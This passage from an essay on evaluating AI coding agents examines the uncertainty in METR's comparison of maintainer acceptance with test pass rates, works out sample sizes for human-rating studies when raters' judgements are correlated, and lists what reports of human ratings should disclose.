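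The 68% is based on only 47 human changes, so sample size alone makes it uncertain by about 13 points either way. The corrected 50% could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The true uncertainty is even larger because four people made all 47 decisions.

The correction also assumes that maintainers misjudge human-written and AI-written code equally often. They might have accepted some of the human changes because they recognised them, since those changes were already part of their projects. They might also have guessed from the style that other code came from an AI. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers' reasons for rejecting suspected AI code ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". However, the 239 practitioners in Roy's *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said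 they did not automatically reject code because an AI wrote it. If maintainers accept only 55% of good AI-written changes, the corrected score should be 62% instead of 50%.

Some of the 32% of human changes that maintainers rejected may reflect stricter standards rather than reviewer error, since a project's standards may have risen after it merged the code. Maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable on average, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches. Averaging the judgements of more reviewers would not remove the effect of stricter standards.

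#### Maintainers against tests

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the tests over the maintainers | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Standard error | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Together, these two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests about 58% of the time, while maintainers accepted about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after correction. Error in the 68% alone could put the corrected gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted about 39% of good changes, which is far outside the margin of error. METR's main finding, that the tests overstate how much of this code maintainers would merge, is therefore much more certain than the exact size of the gap.

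Using raw rather than corrected figures also raises the estimated rejection rate. The technology site LeadDev reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the changes that pass the tests, depending on the model. That range matches the raw figures, which imply an average of about 61%. The corrected average is about 42%.

The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or just a stricter reviewer. Maintainers did not become noticeably harsher or more lenient as they saw more solutions to the same problem.

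The tests are also imperfect. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR checked 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. But it had not chosen those changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

METR warns against reading the results as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might fix many complaints about style. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR favoured the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet,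 is more than a year old, so the figures don't describe current agents.

The study provides even less evidence about progress. METR estimated that corrected acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR dropped the one model that had not been the best of its time. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* refitted the acceptance rates, found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five uncertain acceptance rates can't support that conclusion. In so small a sample, a flat line often predicts best even when there is a real trend, because estimating a slope adds error.

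### How many judgements to collect

Suppose a designer expects users to approve 80% of one agent's work and 74% of another's. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If all judgements are independent, the number needed for each agent is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.06² ≈ 770

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the gap to three points would require a sample roughly four times as large.

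Judgements by the same person are rarely independent, since a lenient rater approves more of everything. If each rater gives m judgements of one agent and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the designer must multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the designer needs about 2,200 judgements per agent. The total would be about 1,500 with a correlation of 0.05 and about 3,700 with 0.2, so it is worth estimating the correlation in a pilot.

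Having each rater judge both agents removes most of this problem. A lenient rater then raises both approval rates by about the same amount, so the leniency largely cancels when the designer subtracts one rate from the other. The table assumes that each rater still gives 20 judgements in total.

| Design | Judgements per agent | Raters in all |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater judges one agent | 2,200 | 220 |
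| Each rater judges ten attempts by each agent | 690 | 69 |
| The same, but raters also differ in which agent they favour | 920 | 92 |

The second row is slightly below 770 because the subtraction removes some of the variation that even independent raters would have added. In the third row, two judgements by one person have a correlation of 0.1 if they are about the same agent and 0.07 if they aren't, so part of each rater's taste remains in the difference.

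Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring who gave which rating. They resampled real ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one of which they had made slightly worse. In a set of social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect the difference in accuracy. When the simulation kept each batch's raters together, it took 2,500. They tried only a few numbers of ratings, so the fivefold increase is approximate, and the ratings concern offensive or unsafe text, not agents. But the formula also predicts an increase, and a designer who ignores how ratings are grouped by rater will report differences that do not exist.

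Several judgements of the same attempt also repeat some of the same information. If ten people judge each of 77 attempts, the designer has 770 judgements but only 77 examples of the agent's work. If verdicts on the same attempt have a correlation of 0.6, the 770 judgements are about as informative as 120 independent ones. To measure an average approval rate, it is usually better to judge new attempts than to add raters to old ones. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, sometimes 40 or more, but mainly for measures that depend on how raters' opinions are divided. Designers also need more raters per attempt when they want to know whether users are split over an agent's behaviour.

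A designer who only wants to rank agents can sometimes stop collecting ratings earlier. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of synthetic voices in Indian languages, the ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters, while the scores were still uncertain. Voices with similar scores could have been in the wrong order.

All these totals are for detecting a difference in approval, which can be much smaller than the difference in quality. With the lenient raters, a fall in quality from 80% to 74% lowers approval only from 92% to 91.1%, and detecting it takes about 15,000 independent judgements per agent instead of 770. A designer would do better to help the raters see what they are missing before paying for tens of thousands more judgements.

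### What a report of human ratings should state

Published guidance on reporting AI evaluations has little to say about human judgements. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 730 recommendations from such guidance and found that 63 of them, or 9%, concerned human evaluation. For others to interpret a set of approvals or ratings, they need to know:

- the exact question, the meaning of each answer, and what raters could see of the agent's work;
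- who the raters were, what they had at stake, and whether they knew which agent they were judging;
- how the designer chose the attempts, and how the analysis treated silence, skipped cases and disagreements;
- the number of attempts, raters and judgements per rater, with margins of error that allow for several judgements by one person;
- how often raters agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers, as counts and not only as a kappa;
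- the raw results beside any corrected ones, with the number of known cases behind the correction and the error rates for each agent;
- the individual judgements, with an anonymous code for each rater.

The last item takes almost no effort to include, yet Pandita and colleagues found few public datasets with such codes. Without them, nobody else can check whether a difference between two agents comes from the agents or from a handful of strict raters.

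METR's report meets much of this standard. It gives the acceptance rate for human changes and the gap both before and after correction, so a reader who doubts the 68% can substitute another figure and recalculate the corrected gap. But METR divided scikit-learn's changes between two maintainers instead of having both review the same ones, so a reader can't tell how often a second maintainer of the same project would have decided differently.
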